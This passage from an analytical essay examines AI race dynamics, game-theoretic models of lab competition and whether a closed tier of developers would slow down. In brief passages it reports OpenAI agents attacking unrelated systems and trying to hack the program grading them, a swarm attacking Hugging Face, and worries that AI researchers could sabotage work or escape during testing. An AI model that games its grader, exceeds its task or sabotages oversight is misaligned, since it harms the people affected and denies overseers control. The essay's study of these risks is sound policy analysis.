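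Removing the two forces in turn gives a fairer idea of their size, but the result depends on the order. If arriving first no longer helps a lab win but each still ignores the danger to the others, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 per cent. That closes 63 of the 69 percentage points between racing and the common rule, or 91 per cent of the gap. If instead each lab counts all the hazard it creates but still competes for the prize, the chance falls only to 33 per cent, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for 39 per cent of the gap. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts a third of the danger it creates in effect gives three times the weight to every benefit of speed, including the prize. Averaged over the two orders, the contest explains about 65 per cent of the gap. When Gan starts from a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead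 of 75, the contest's average share is 44 per cent and the ignored hazard explains the larger part.

Closing entry removes neither force. Three members who build separately and compete for the same customers are still in the table's racing case. To reach the 12 per cent case, they would have to divide the prize in a way that did not depend on who finished first. Whether they would keep to that agreement, or to a common rule, is a separate question.

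Restraint by a single member achieves much less. If one of three labs cuts its research to 0.06 per cent, its rivals slow only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. That is 27 per cent of the reduction the same rule would bring if it bound all three. Gan finds that when all labs are nearly level, rivals slow down only if the prize exceeds N × (N − 2) times the value a lab keeps without winning, where N is the number of labs. With two labs that threshold is zero, so a rival always slows a little. With four labs it is eight times that value, and if the prize is smaller, the others speed up to take advantage. This modestly favours a very small tier.

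Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee, but made no commitment about speed. In the model, the accord does not change the racing hurdle. It could still lower the risk by raising safety effort, but the labs would undo part of the gain. If every lab raised the share of its computing power spent on safety from 5 to 25 per cent, racing labs would also raise the share spent on capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, taking it from customers, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 53.6 per cent. A common rule with the same safety effort would lower it to 4.1 per cent. Writing the accord into law would not change this, because each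 lab would still choose its own speed.

That verdict follows closely from how Gan built the model, which treats safety effort and speed as separate choices, so an audit cannot delay anything. A real audit that found a serious problem might lead a company to postpone an AI model, and Gan acknowledges that he does not measure how well the accord's oversight would work.

### Fewer labs, or more open ones

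The effect of having fewer labs depends on how the hazard is divided among them. In Gan's main case, the industry's total hazard at a given speed is the same however many labs there are, and each lab causes an equal share. A new entrant therefore gives every lab another rival and a smaller share of the hazard. The racing hurdle is 0.050 with two labs, 0.083 with three and 0.106 with four. Going from three labs to two lengthens the takeoff by almost ten months and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53 per cent, which is the best quantitative support in the literature for a small tier. The figures for four and five labs are less believable because the labs put 95 per cent of their resources into research and 5 per cent into safety, leaving nothing for serving customers. They do this only because Gan leaves customer revenue out of what labs maximise.

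In the alternative case, each lab's frontier carries its own fixed amount of hazard. The formula then gives a hurdle of 0.075 with two labs, 0.083 with three, 0.080 with four and 0.075 with five, so competition hardly depends on the number of labs. Each lab may do less research as more enter, but total risk still rises with each lab in all the cases Gan calculated, from one to five, because each new lab adds its own hazard. A tier would be safer on either assumption. But if the alternative is closer to the truth, closing entry helps by reducing the number of dangerous projects, and it gains the remaining members very little time.

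With only one lab, the main formula reduces to the common rule's hurdle, so a lone developer would take the full 69 months. Like the single team in Armstrong and colleagues' model, it is patient because competition is the only reason to hurry included in this model.

Gan's result on publication fits least well with a closed tier, because in this model openness produces the slowdown that a tier is meant to achieve through closure. If every lab published all its capability findings at once, they would all work from one shared frontier and none could get ahead, which would end the contest. Each lab's research would also move everyone forward together, so each would bear the full hazard that its work added. The labs would then slow to the pace of the common rule without anybody imposing it.

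The argument holds only if publication is complete and immediate. Publishing a few months late gives the publisher a head start, and private research on the side restarts the race. Publication would also give the methods to foreign rivals, whom Gan leaves out. This is a serious obstacle for a closed tier, because outsiders would need published methods for building AI agents to break the ban. Members could instead share everything only with one another, which would have the same effect on their incentives if nothing leaked and no member held anything back.

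A milder version might be easier to use. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies should spend a minimum share of their computing power, eventually perhaps 25 per cent, on safety research whose code and results they publish, with limited exceptions. A company that used this share for capability research would pay the whole cost of work that also benefited its competitors, so a regulator would not have to judge which research is really about safety. The group suggests making total research transparency part of an agreement between countries, and thinks it would be less attractive for the United States to adopt alone.

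### How much weight the figures can bear

The starting figures of 18 months, 75 per cent and three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which offered them "for the sake of example" and described itself as highly uncertain. The most important figure comes from the same example, in which the group guessed that risk assessments with a government cap could reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 per cent. Gan assumed that a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff would achieve the same reduction, and from this he calculated the 0.086 units of safety knowledge a month. The model's estimate of what time is worth therefore rests on one group's judgement about a different policy.

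A lower rate of learning changes the results sharply. At three quarters of Gan's rate, racing labs put everything except their 5 per cent for safety into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 89 per cent. At a rate a quarter higher than Gan's, they raise the share for capability research from 50 to 61 per cent, which cancels some of the benefit of faster learning, and the chance of catastrophe is 66 per cent.

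If safety research produces no knowledge, delay makes matters worse at every research share, because each extra month adds exposure to systems that are no better understood. Shorter takeoffs also weaken the case for delay, because they spread the same total danger over fewer months. With a takeoff of nine months instead of 18, the harm from a month of exposure is 0.064 instead of 0.026, while the benefit of a month's knowledge hardly changes. The value of a month falls by almost half, to about 0.046. For takeoffs shorter than about 13 months, Gan could not find any strength of contest that would make labs settle on 50 per cent research, so the main comparison no longer works.

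The result also depends on how dangerous full speed is. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report median risks of 5 to 10 per cent. Those surveys do not assume a rapid takeoff, so he has reason to go higher, but many readers will start from the survey range. If the risk at full speed is below about 12 per cent, his labs race at full speed even without a prize, because they are impatient and ignore part of the hazard. A common rule would still help a little. If his figures are scaled down to a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, the best common rule would halve the research share, which gains the same four months as in the earlier example, and would lower the risk to about 4 per cent. The huge slowdowns in the table make sense only for someone who already believes that the danger is very high.

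### Staying inside the safety range

In Gan's model, knowledge grows steadily and labs always know the danger they face. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, gives a less mechanical account in *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025). Each developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful system it has built or deployed so far, and a safety range, which runs up to the most powerful system it could build or deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range.

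Three abilities make this possible. Safety progress extends the range, risk evaluation shows where the frontier and the edge of the range are, and capability restraint holds the frontier back when it is about to leave the range. Carlsmith compares the task to exploring a dark cave where some surfaces carry a slime that gives off poison gas when touched. Safety progress is a lamp that melts the slime, risk evaluation is a weak torch, and capability restraint is the explorers' ability to stand still until the way is clear.

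Closing entry and setting a common rule would improve restraint, but would not directly improve safety progress or risk evaluation. A tier that paused for a year with poor risk evaluation might resume without knowing whether it was safe to continue. Carlsmith also points out that every developer has its own capability frontier and safety range, and that one careful developer does not protect anyone from a careless one. This is a reason to have fewer developers, even if none of them is especially good at safety.

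Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use this picture to argue that racing wastes much of the safety research meant to make it acceptable. A large part of that research is risk evaluation, such as tests for dangerous abilities or hidden objectives. Discovering that a system is unsafe does little good if competition prevents anyone from stopping its release. Racing also makes methods for controlling AI systems that may be untrustworthy less useful, since most researchers expect these methods to work only up to a certain level of capability.

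Their second argument applies even if no one stops. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long with each generation of systems before the next replaces it. They therefore do less safety work at each level and reach the next one less prepared.

A familiar reply is that slowing progress at the frontier would also slow safety research, because researchers learn most from the most capable systems and may soon rely on them to do the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list this among the best arguments for racing. Their point about each generation of systems partly answers it, because a developer that moves at half speed still reaches the stronger systems and has twice as long to study them. The reply is stronger against a long halt at a fixed level of capability, during which researchers might run out of things to learn from the systems they had.

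They add that many of the dangers need a social response that better AI will not provide. Passing laws, reaching agreements between rival governments and adapting institutions take time, and the secrecy of a race hinders public debate. A closed tier would gain time for this work but keep much of the secrecy.

### What researchers would do with the time

People proposed a pause as early as 2023. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, one of the companies in the race, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense then because nobody had a good answer for what to do with it. The models of that time could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception, cheating or hacking. Studying alignment on them, he writes, was like running experiments on bacteria to understand human psychology.

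He thinks the situation in 2026 is completely different, and calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight". They now misbehave in ways that researchers can examine. In his main example, a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used it for alignment.

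Amodei's reasoning conflicts with the way Gan counts time. If research on weak systems taught almost nothing about strong ones in 2023, research at the start of the takeoff, where most of Gan's extra months fall, may teach less about the end of it than Gan assumes. The gap between weak and strong systems is smaller than in 2023, since the takeoff begins with systems that can already automate machine-learning engineering, but it is still a reason to save time for later. Amodei also has a commercial interest in coordinated pacing, which would let his company slow down without losing customers. His estimate of a year or two is an opinion based on experience, not measurement.

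The realistic uses of extra time depend on how much there is. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, sorts the possibilities by political will. He allows about ten years for safety work if there is strong international cooperation, one to three years if the US government secures a lead, and two to nine months if a leading company has only its own lead to use. A closed tier with government backing but foreign competition would probably belong in the middle group.

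Some uses need far longer than that. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) discusses a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent advocates of a halt, to spend the time making humans more intelligent so that they could solve alignment. Carlsmith expects biological methods to take more than a decade. Copying a human brain into a computer could eventually produce faster researchers, but he thinks the technology is still quite far away. Advanced AI could speed up its development significantly, though he would still expect AIs to become capable alignment researchers first.

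He would prefer to use a short delay for automated alignment research, in which AI systems do most of the work. Human specialists are scarce and slow, while AI systems can work in large numbers at high speed, so even a few months could allow a great deal of research. This use also fits a tier best, because a research system that plans and runs its own experiments is an AI agent, and only members could have one.

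Automated researchers need to be trustworthy before they can make other systems trustworthy. The AI Futures Project worries that capable systems could sabotage AI research or align the next model to themselves, so one of its proposals would require companies to do AI research only with models at least nine months old. Carlsmith considers it plausible that developers can make automated researchers safe and effective, but does not say they have done so. If they cannot, humans would do most of the research during a one-year pause, and Gan's estimate of what they would learn in that year would seem optimistic.

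Excluding outsiders is a drawback here too. University groups and independent laboratories could still study AI services, but the ban would cut them off from agents, and the gold mine Amodei describes is in agents' behaviour. Members could give selected outsiders supervised access. Otherwise, there would be more time to work on the central problem but fewer people working on it.

Carlsmith also estimates how much a delay must reduce the risk from misaligned AI to be worthwhile. About 0.75 per cent of the world's population dies each year, and safe, very advanced AI might have helped some of those people live much longer. He puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes, such as nuclear war or engineered pandemics, at about 0.1 per cent. Even if safe AI would prevent all of these deaths and remove this risk, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk from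 misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. The lower figure applies to people who care mainly about humanity's long-term survival, and the higher one to those who care mainly about people alive today.

Gan's 12-month delay lowers the risk by 28 points, and even a twentieth of that benefit would pass Carlsmith's test. So the case for a few years of delay holds even if the model has large errors. The case weakens as the easy discoveries run out, which is why Carlsmith rejects the idea that restraint is worthwhile however low the remaining risk. He also assumes in his calculation that governments can start and stop a slowdown sensibly and without side effects. Outside that ideal case, his greatest worry is that restraint would concentrate power, especially if one country or coalition used AI-powered military dominance to impose it on others. A tier that polices outsiders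 with its own agents would be close to doing that.

### Does it matter who builds?

If nobody yet knows how to build a highly capable agent safely, trusted developers do not know either. A developer can be trusted for its intentions, its security and perhaps its willingness to follow rules without knowing how to make an agent reliable. An agent that escapes control does the same damage whether a company, an army or an international institution trained it. In Carlsmith's terms, a government cannot extend a developer's safety range by admitting it to the tier.

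This objection is especially awkward for proposals like MAGIC, which would cap the computing power of everyone except one institution. If the cap is low enough that systems above it might be safe, other countries will want to exceed it and will ask why they may not. If it is high enough that systems above it are probably dangerous, the institution's own systems will probably be dangerous too. People who find this persuasive would rather have a ban with no exemptions, which they think would be easier to defend in public. A government can more readily accept that something is too dangerous for anyone to build than that a rival may build it when the government itself may not.

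Defenders of a tier can answer that their argument relies on gaining time, and that trust matters because it makes this possible. A developer that has no competitors and follows a rule like MAGIC's, moving on only after it has built something safe, is less dangerous than one that would have to break the rule to survive, even if both know equally little at the start. Trust also matters directly for dangers other than loss of control, such as model theft or deliberate misuse.

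The value of the extra time depends on whether the tier's members learn during the pause and stop if they don't. Gan models a case in which safety research teaches nothing. The labs then have no reason to slow down, whether they are racing or coordinated, because the model assumes they will complete the takeoff and a slower one only exposes them to risk for longer. People who doubt that anyone can learn to build such agents safely conclude instead that nobody should attempt the takeoff. A tier would satisfy them only if its members were willing to hold exclusive permission to build AI agents for years without using it.

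## Would the members of the tier still race one another?

Members of a closed tier would still compete with one another. In Gan's model, three labs race for as long as they compete for one prize, and only a common rule slows them to a safe pace. But each lab chooses its research share without first seeing what the others do. Members of a tier would watch each other for years and could speed up if a rival did. The prospect of that response might keep them all slow, with no outside authority to force them.

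### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models when two profit-seeking firms would hold back in this way. Each firm chooses a development speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (full speed), and its capability, A, is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and the readiness of institutions, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. A firm at full speed gains capability faster than the threshold rises, and a firm at speed g keeps pace with it.

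The danger depends on D, the distance by which the more capable firm's technology exceeds the threshold:

hazard = 0 when D ≤ 0, and λ₀ + φ(D) when D > 0

Here λ₀ is the jump in danger, possibly zero, when technology crosses the threshold, and φ(D) grows with the distance D at a constant or decreasing rate. During a pause, technology above the threshold stays dangerous until safety catches up. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

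Until then, firm 1 earns a profit of e^(αA₁ − βA₂) at each moment. Its own progress raises that profit at the rate α and its rival's progress lowers it at the rate β. Because α is larger than β, equal progress makes both firms richer. A firm's payoff adds up its profits over time, discounted at a rate r and weighted by the chance that no disaster has happened yet:

payoff = ∫ e^(−rt) × (chance of surviving to time t) × e^(αA₁ − βA₂) dt

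Suppose the firms start level with each other and with the threshold. If both pace at speed g, each receives 1/(r − g(α − β)) for every unit of its current profit. If both race and the hazard is a constant λ, each receives 1/(r − (α − β) + λ). Racing together makes profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) but adds a hazard of λ, so the firms do better by pacing if λ is larger. Where the hazard rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh use the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same.

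A leader whose rival will race whatever happens gives up (1 − g)α of its own profit growth by slowing to speed g. If the hazard is larger than that loss, the leader gains from slowing down alone, at least for a while. This cutoff and the first one divide the possibilities into three regions. The middle column uses g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, from one of the paper's examples.

| Effective hazard | In the example | What can be an equilibrium |
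|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Only racing |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing, but not racing |

A tier's founding agreement would matter most in the middle region. With a discount rate of 3 and an effective hazard of 0.9, pacing together is worth 0.4 to each firm and racing together about 0.345, so both would rather pace. But in the paper's example, if its rival keeps racing, a leader receives 0.3396 for each unit of its profit by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing too. With the same danger and profits, the firms may therefore pace or race, depending only on what each expects the other to do. An agreement could change those expectations, and neither firm would then gain by breaking it.

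In the lowest region, an agreement without outside enforcement fails. Fudenberg and Koh consider the harshest threat available, in which both firms pace until one departs from the plan, after which both race forever. This threat works only when pacing together leaves the firms at least as well off as racing together, a condition that gives the same lower cutoff.

### What moves a pair from racing to pacing

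Faster safety progress, greater danger and more patient firms all favour pacing. In the example, raising safety progress, g, from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the cutoffs to 0.2 and 0.4, so two firms facing a constant hazard of 0.45 move from the region where they can only race to one where racing is not an equilibrium. This is a good argument for members to pool their alignment work. But when the hazard climbs steadily from zero instead of jumping at the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as capability.

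The gap between the cutoffs is (1 − g)β, so the middle region exists only because one firm's progress hurts the other. If β rises and α stays the same, the lower cutoff falls because racing together brings less, while the upper cutoff does not move. Fiercer rivals therefore have more to gain from an agreement, but would be just as able to race without one.

Whether members stop also depends on where they start. In the equilibrium with pacing, a firm that is behind always races to catch up, while the leader chooses whether to stop and wait for it. A member several months ahead would have to give up its lead, and will do so only if safety is close enough behind. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other values as before, even two level firms wait only if the threshold can reach them within about 0.12 units of time, in which their profits would grow about 13 per cent if both raced. If the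 threshold would take longer, the lost growth and continued danger outweigh the benefit of waiting, and both keep racing. If a tier were founded after its members' systems were already far ahead of safety research, none of them might have a reason to stop.

Firms acting in their own interest can also agree to something riskier than pacing. For some values in the middle region, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which the firms depart from the threshold and take turns developing, and both earn more than they would by pacing. Governments that relied on members' mutual interest would need to check what the members had agreed to.

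The model leaves out some obstacles to pacing. In the model, the safety threshold rises by itself, whereas real alignment work competes with capability research for chips and staff. Both firms also know exactly where the threshold is, so they never disagree over whether a system is safe. But the firms care only about their own profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if they also counted the harm to everyone else.

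### Hidden progress

A company may finish a model months before releasing it, and rivals can respond only to what they see. In an extension of the formal model, capability becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only after a fixed lag, L. A firm that breaks the agreement can develop at full speed for that long before its rival notices. By then it has a lead of L × (1 − g), which it keeps even if the rival starts racing.

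Below the lower cutoff, no lag is short enough to allow pacing, and above the upper cutoff, firms can pace at any lag because the extra danger outweighs what a secret sprint would earn. Between the cutoffs, the agreement survives only if the lag is short enough. With the example's values, the paper's formula puts the longest workable lag at about 0.61 units of time for a constant hazard of 0.9, and about 0.20 for a hazard of 0.7. One unit is the time in which profits would grow 2.7-fold if both firms raced. If that took a year, the longest workable lag would be about seven months at a hazard of 0.9 and about two and a half months at 0.7.

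These firms are extremely impatient. At a discount rate of 1.5 instead of 3, the first figure would rise from 0.61 to about 1.4. The numbers are useful mainly for showing that the less dangerous the members think their technology is, the sooner they must be able to catch a cheat.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, could shorten the lag. Mutual inspections within a tier could do the same. Their extension also treats a system as harmless until release, although an agent can escape or cause damage during testing. Including that danger in the model would make secret sprints somewhat less attractive.

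### When a shared catastrophe does not deter

Greater danger helps the firms above to hold back. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that in a race to deploy AGI it does nothing of the kind. In his model, two players are close to deployment. The first to deploy is the leader and pays a cost, I. With probability p the system works as intended and is worth V, of which the other player, the follower, gets a share s. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each player C. The expected payoffs are:

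leader: (1 − s) × pV − (1 − p) × C − I

follower: s × pV − (1 − p) × C

The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same for the leader and the follower, so it does not affect a player's choice between the two. Leading is better once V exceeds I/((1 − 2s)p), which does not depend on C. But deployment has a positive expected value for the leader only if V exceeds (I + (1 − p)C)/((1 − s)p). Tan calls the range between these thresholds the suicide region, because players there rush to deploy a system that they expect to leave them worse off.

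Suppose deploying a system costs 10 and succeeds with probability 0.8, failure causes a catastrophe that costs each player 100, and the follower gets no share of the system's value. Players then compete to deploy once the system is worth 12.5, although deployment has a positive expected payoff only above 37.5. If the system is worth 30, the leader expects to lose 6, but a follower expects to lose 20, so each would rather lead. If the catastrophe costs 1,000, the first threshold stays at 12.5 and the second rises to 262.5, so players race at an expected loss over a wider range of values.

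Racing gets worse if each player trusts its own precautions more than its rival's. Suppose a player thinks that its own system would work with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7. With C at 100, the player would estimate that deploying first reduces expected harm by 10. That offsets the whole cost of deployment, so the player would deploy even a worthless system to keep its rival out. Tan calls this gain the saviour premium, and it grows with the danger. Governments would choose the members of a tier for their trustworthiness, and members who believed they were trustworthy could be the most inclined to hurry.

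Tan adds that the catastrophe also cancels out with more than two players, because it appears in every player's payoff. If he is right, reducing the field to two competitors would not restore caution. He also predicts that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race, because the winner would still take everything.

### Which assumption makes the difference

Tan's comparison is between going first and going second. It has no place for a third outcome, in which nobody deploys yet. That outcome is easy to add. Suppose that if one player holds back, the other deploys at once with probability q, and otherwise both stay as they are, which counts as zero. With no share for the follower, a player now prefers to deploy if

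pV − I > (1 − q) × (1 − p) × C

Tan's result is the case where q is 1, which makes the right-hand side zero. In the example with the system worth 30, the left-hand side is 14. If the catastrophe costs 100, a player deploys when it thinks the chance of its rival deploying is above 30 per cent. If the catastrophe costs 1,000, it deploys only when that chance is above 93 per cent. Greater danger therefore does deter deployment when there is a real chance that the rival will also wait.

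In Fudenberg and Koh's game, a firm can pause and start again, its rival sees this and can respond, and both keep earning while they wait. Tan's players make one final choice for the whole prize. His result also disagrees with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who found that cooperation can be stable when the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan explains that their players decide before the race begins, whereas his are already racing and assume the rival will accelerate.

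For most of the tier's existence, its members would be in a situation closer to Fudenberg and Koh's game, making many small decisions about speed while watching one another. Tan's model fits the last stage better, when one member believes that its next system will decide the race. He thinks monitoring would help until then, because a leader that can see its rival is nowhere near deployment can be careful. Once the rival is close to deploying, the same information could lead members to rush, because one that learns it is about to lose may deploy an unsafe system first.

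Tan's main remedy for racing is to share the prize. If the follower receives half, nobody gains by being first. In the example where a catastrophe means a loss of 100, giving the follower 40 per cent is enough to make the players wait until deployment is worthwhile for them jointly. A few members could write such a split into their founding agreement more easily than a whole industry could. But Tan's model assumes that the winner would dominate its rival in every domain, including the military, and it is hard to see who could then make the winner share.

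### How people behave in a small race

Experiments can partly show whether real decision-makers respond to danger or to each other. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment, and matched them in pairs as rival technology companies. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps. If both chose safe development, they earned 1 point each, and if both chose unsafe development, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6.

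Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after every round. The player who had gone further won a prize of 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split it. The winner then risked losing all its earnings. The chance of this was the share of its choices that had been unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

Players would often have done better if both had been cautious. In a nine-round race, the expected length, two players who were always safe would earn 59 points each. Two who were always unsafe would expect about 27 points each if the maximum risk was 60 per cent, and about 7 if it was 90 per cent. Yet from the second round on, participants chose unsafe development 56 per cent of the time in both the 60 and 90 per cent groups, and 64 per cent of the time in the 10 per cent group.

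Both of the researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent made no detectable difference, and people's appetite for risk, measured with a separate choice between gambles, did not predict how they played. The 10 per cent group, which the researchers added later, took more risks than the other two, so players responded a little to danger, but not in proportion to it. These results do not confirm Tan's model, in which danger fails to deter because everyone shares it, since the risk in the experiment fell only on the winner.

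Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for patterns they had not predicted. The clearest was that players tended to match their opponent's previous choice. In the fullest analysis, which covers 338 people and 2,888 decisions, a player who had just chosen safe development had about 1.8 times the odds of choosing unsafe development next if the opponent had just chosen unsafe rather than safe development. The effect is weaker and narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.057) in the form of analysis they had registered, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others.

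The evidence is thinner for the claim in the paper's title, that those who fall behind take more risks. After a round in which both players had been safe, each extra step of lead cut the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. That result is barely significant in one of the two full versions of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113), and the two differ only in whether they include the player's first choice. The pattern disappears among players who had just chosen unsafe development themselves. The claim remains plausible, but this experiment supports it only weakly.

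For a tier, the tendency to copy an opponent is the more important finding. Copying makes a threat to race believable, but it also means that one breach could spread quickly. The experiment cannot show whether having fewer rivals reduces racing, because every race had two players. In any single round, two unsafe players earned more than two safe ones, so restraint was worthwhile only because of the risk at the end.

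### Language models, and races with more than two

A follow-up paper, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026), put language models into the same game. It compared 60 sequences of play from each of seven models with 340 from the human experiment. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56 per cent of the time. The models ranged from 17 per cent (GPT-5-nano) to 83 per cent (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite), with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22 per cent and Claude Opus 5 at 33 per cent.

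Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five players, using two small OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time with three, four and five players, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84, 87 and 84 per cent of the time. Neither model's rate rose or fell steadily, and Pham and colleagues warn against attributing the differences to group size, because adding players also changes the payments and lengthens the instructions. For example, when everyone develops safely, each player earns 0.33 points a round in a three-player race, earns nothing with four players and loses 0.2 points with five.

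Falling behind had no consistent effect either. With no description of its character, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 20 per cent of the time when it was leading and 33 per cent when it was last. When the instructions described its company's chief as a risk-taker, it did so 63 per cent of the time when leading and 50 per cent when last. GPT-5.4-nano hardly responded to its position. These descriptions had far more effect than anything in the race. Moving from the most cautious to the boldest raised the rate of unsafe development by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

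It is also unclear whether such models understand the game. In a separate test, the Chinese model Qwen2.5-7B recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. The results are weak evidence of how companies or governments would behave, and the effect of adding a third or fourth rival remains untested in both people and models.

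### Why a small group may keep an agreement more easily

Without such tests, the best guide is the theory of repeated games, which economists use to explain why some price-fixing agreements last. For example, suppose N members have agreed to pace and equally share a market worth 100 a month. If one member secretly races, it captures the whole market until the others find out k months later. Then everybody races, and competition reduces profits to zero.

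Suppose each month counts for 0.9 as much as the one before, partly because members prefer money sooner and partly because the agreement might end for some other reason. With two members, keeping the agreement brings 50 a month, worth 500 in total. If detection takes six months, cheating brings in 469, so both members keep the agreement. If it takes seven months, cheating brings in 522, and the agreement fails.

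In general, the agreement holds if 1/N is at least 1 − δ^k, where δ is the weight on the next month and k is the delay in months. The table gives the longest delay, in whole months, for which the agreement holds.

| Members | Monthly share of each | Longest delay with δ = 0.9 | Longest delay with δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 6 months | 3 months |
| 3 | 33 | 3 months | 1 month |
| 5 | 20 | 2 months | 1 month |
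| 10 | 10 | 1 month | None |

Small groups do better because each member has more to lose by cheating. A cheat gains the whole market whatever the group's size, but a member of a pair risks losing 50 a month, while a member of a group of ten risks only 10. The last column represents a period, such as an intelligence explosion, when events move faster and the future is less certain. Members would then need to detect cheating sooner, just when a secret month of research would gain the most.

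Cheating is also easier to detect in a small group. A group of two has one relationship to monitor, a group of five has ten, and a group of ten has 45. A member that finds itself unexpectedly behind has one suspect in a group of two and nine in a group of ten.

A smaller tier also has fewer false alarms. Suppose each member has a 1 per cent chance each month of wrongly appearing to break the agreement, perhaps because an honest discovery made its models suddenly better. If any alarm ends the agreement, the chance that it ends within two years is 38 per cent with two members and 70 per cent with five. Members could forgive a first alarm, but a member that wanted to cheat would take advantage of that.

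### Two members who are nearly equal

All of this favours a tier of two, but two well-matched members may still be the hardest to keep from racing. The example assumed that a cheat loses everything once the others find out. In AI development it would probably keep some of its lead, as the secretive firm in Fudenberg and Koh's game does. If the cheat keeps a quarter of the market forever, the longest delay that a pair can sustain falls from six months to three. If it keeps 40 per cent, the delay falls to one month. If it keeps half, the same share it would have had by being honest, the pair cannot sustain even a month's delay. In Tan's model the winner keeps everything, so the threat to race afterwards does not deter cheating.

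A secret lead is worth more when members are nearly equal. If pacing means developing at half speed, a member that secretly works at full speed for six months gains three months of full-speed progress. That would decide which of two level members was first, but it would not change the order of two members who were a year apart. One-off race models give similar results. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a close runner-up drives the leader to cut precautions, and in Polborn's, a race between two equals is the most dangerous.

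Evenly matched members can reach an agreement more easily because neither has to give up a lead. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, two level firms at the threshold can pace together. But such a pair may also find the agreement tempting to break, so it would depend more than any other pair on quick and reliable inspection. An unequal pair has more trouble reaching an agreement, because the leader must first be willing to wait.

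If the two members of a pair accuse each other of cheating, there is also no third member to examine the evidence, and if one leaves, no group remains. Admitting a third would provide someone to examine the evidence, but in the example it would also cut the time the members have to catch a cheat from six months to three.

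## Have the leading AI companies slowed down together?

The five or so American companies at the frontier of AI offer a partial test of these theories. They are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI. They resemble the small groups of close rivals in the theoretical models, but unlike in a closed tier, a newcomer with enough money and chips can still join them, and nobody sets or enforces a pace. Their conduct can therefore show whether a few strong rivals slow down together voluntarily, but not what a ban on entry or an enforced common rule would add. It is also a single case covering less than a year, with no larger group of companies for comparison.

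### What the companies promised

In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its safety policy, which had committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This condition resembles the leader's choice in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, where a team can be only as careful as its lead over the runner-up allows. When rivals are close together, a company with such a policy would seldom have to pause.

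In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI research, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, which is the problem the race models describe.

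Amodei went further on 12 September, for two reasons. One was that AI had advanced much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The other was a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by a swarm of OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His plan had three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, limits on the rate of progress agreed among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

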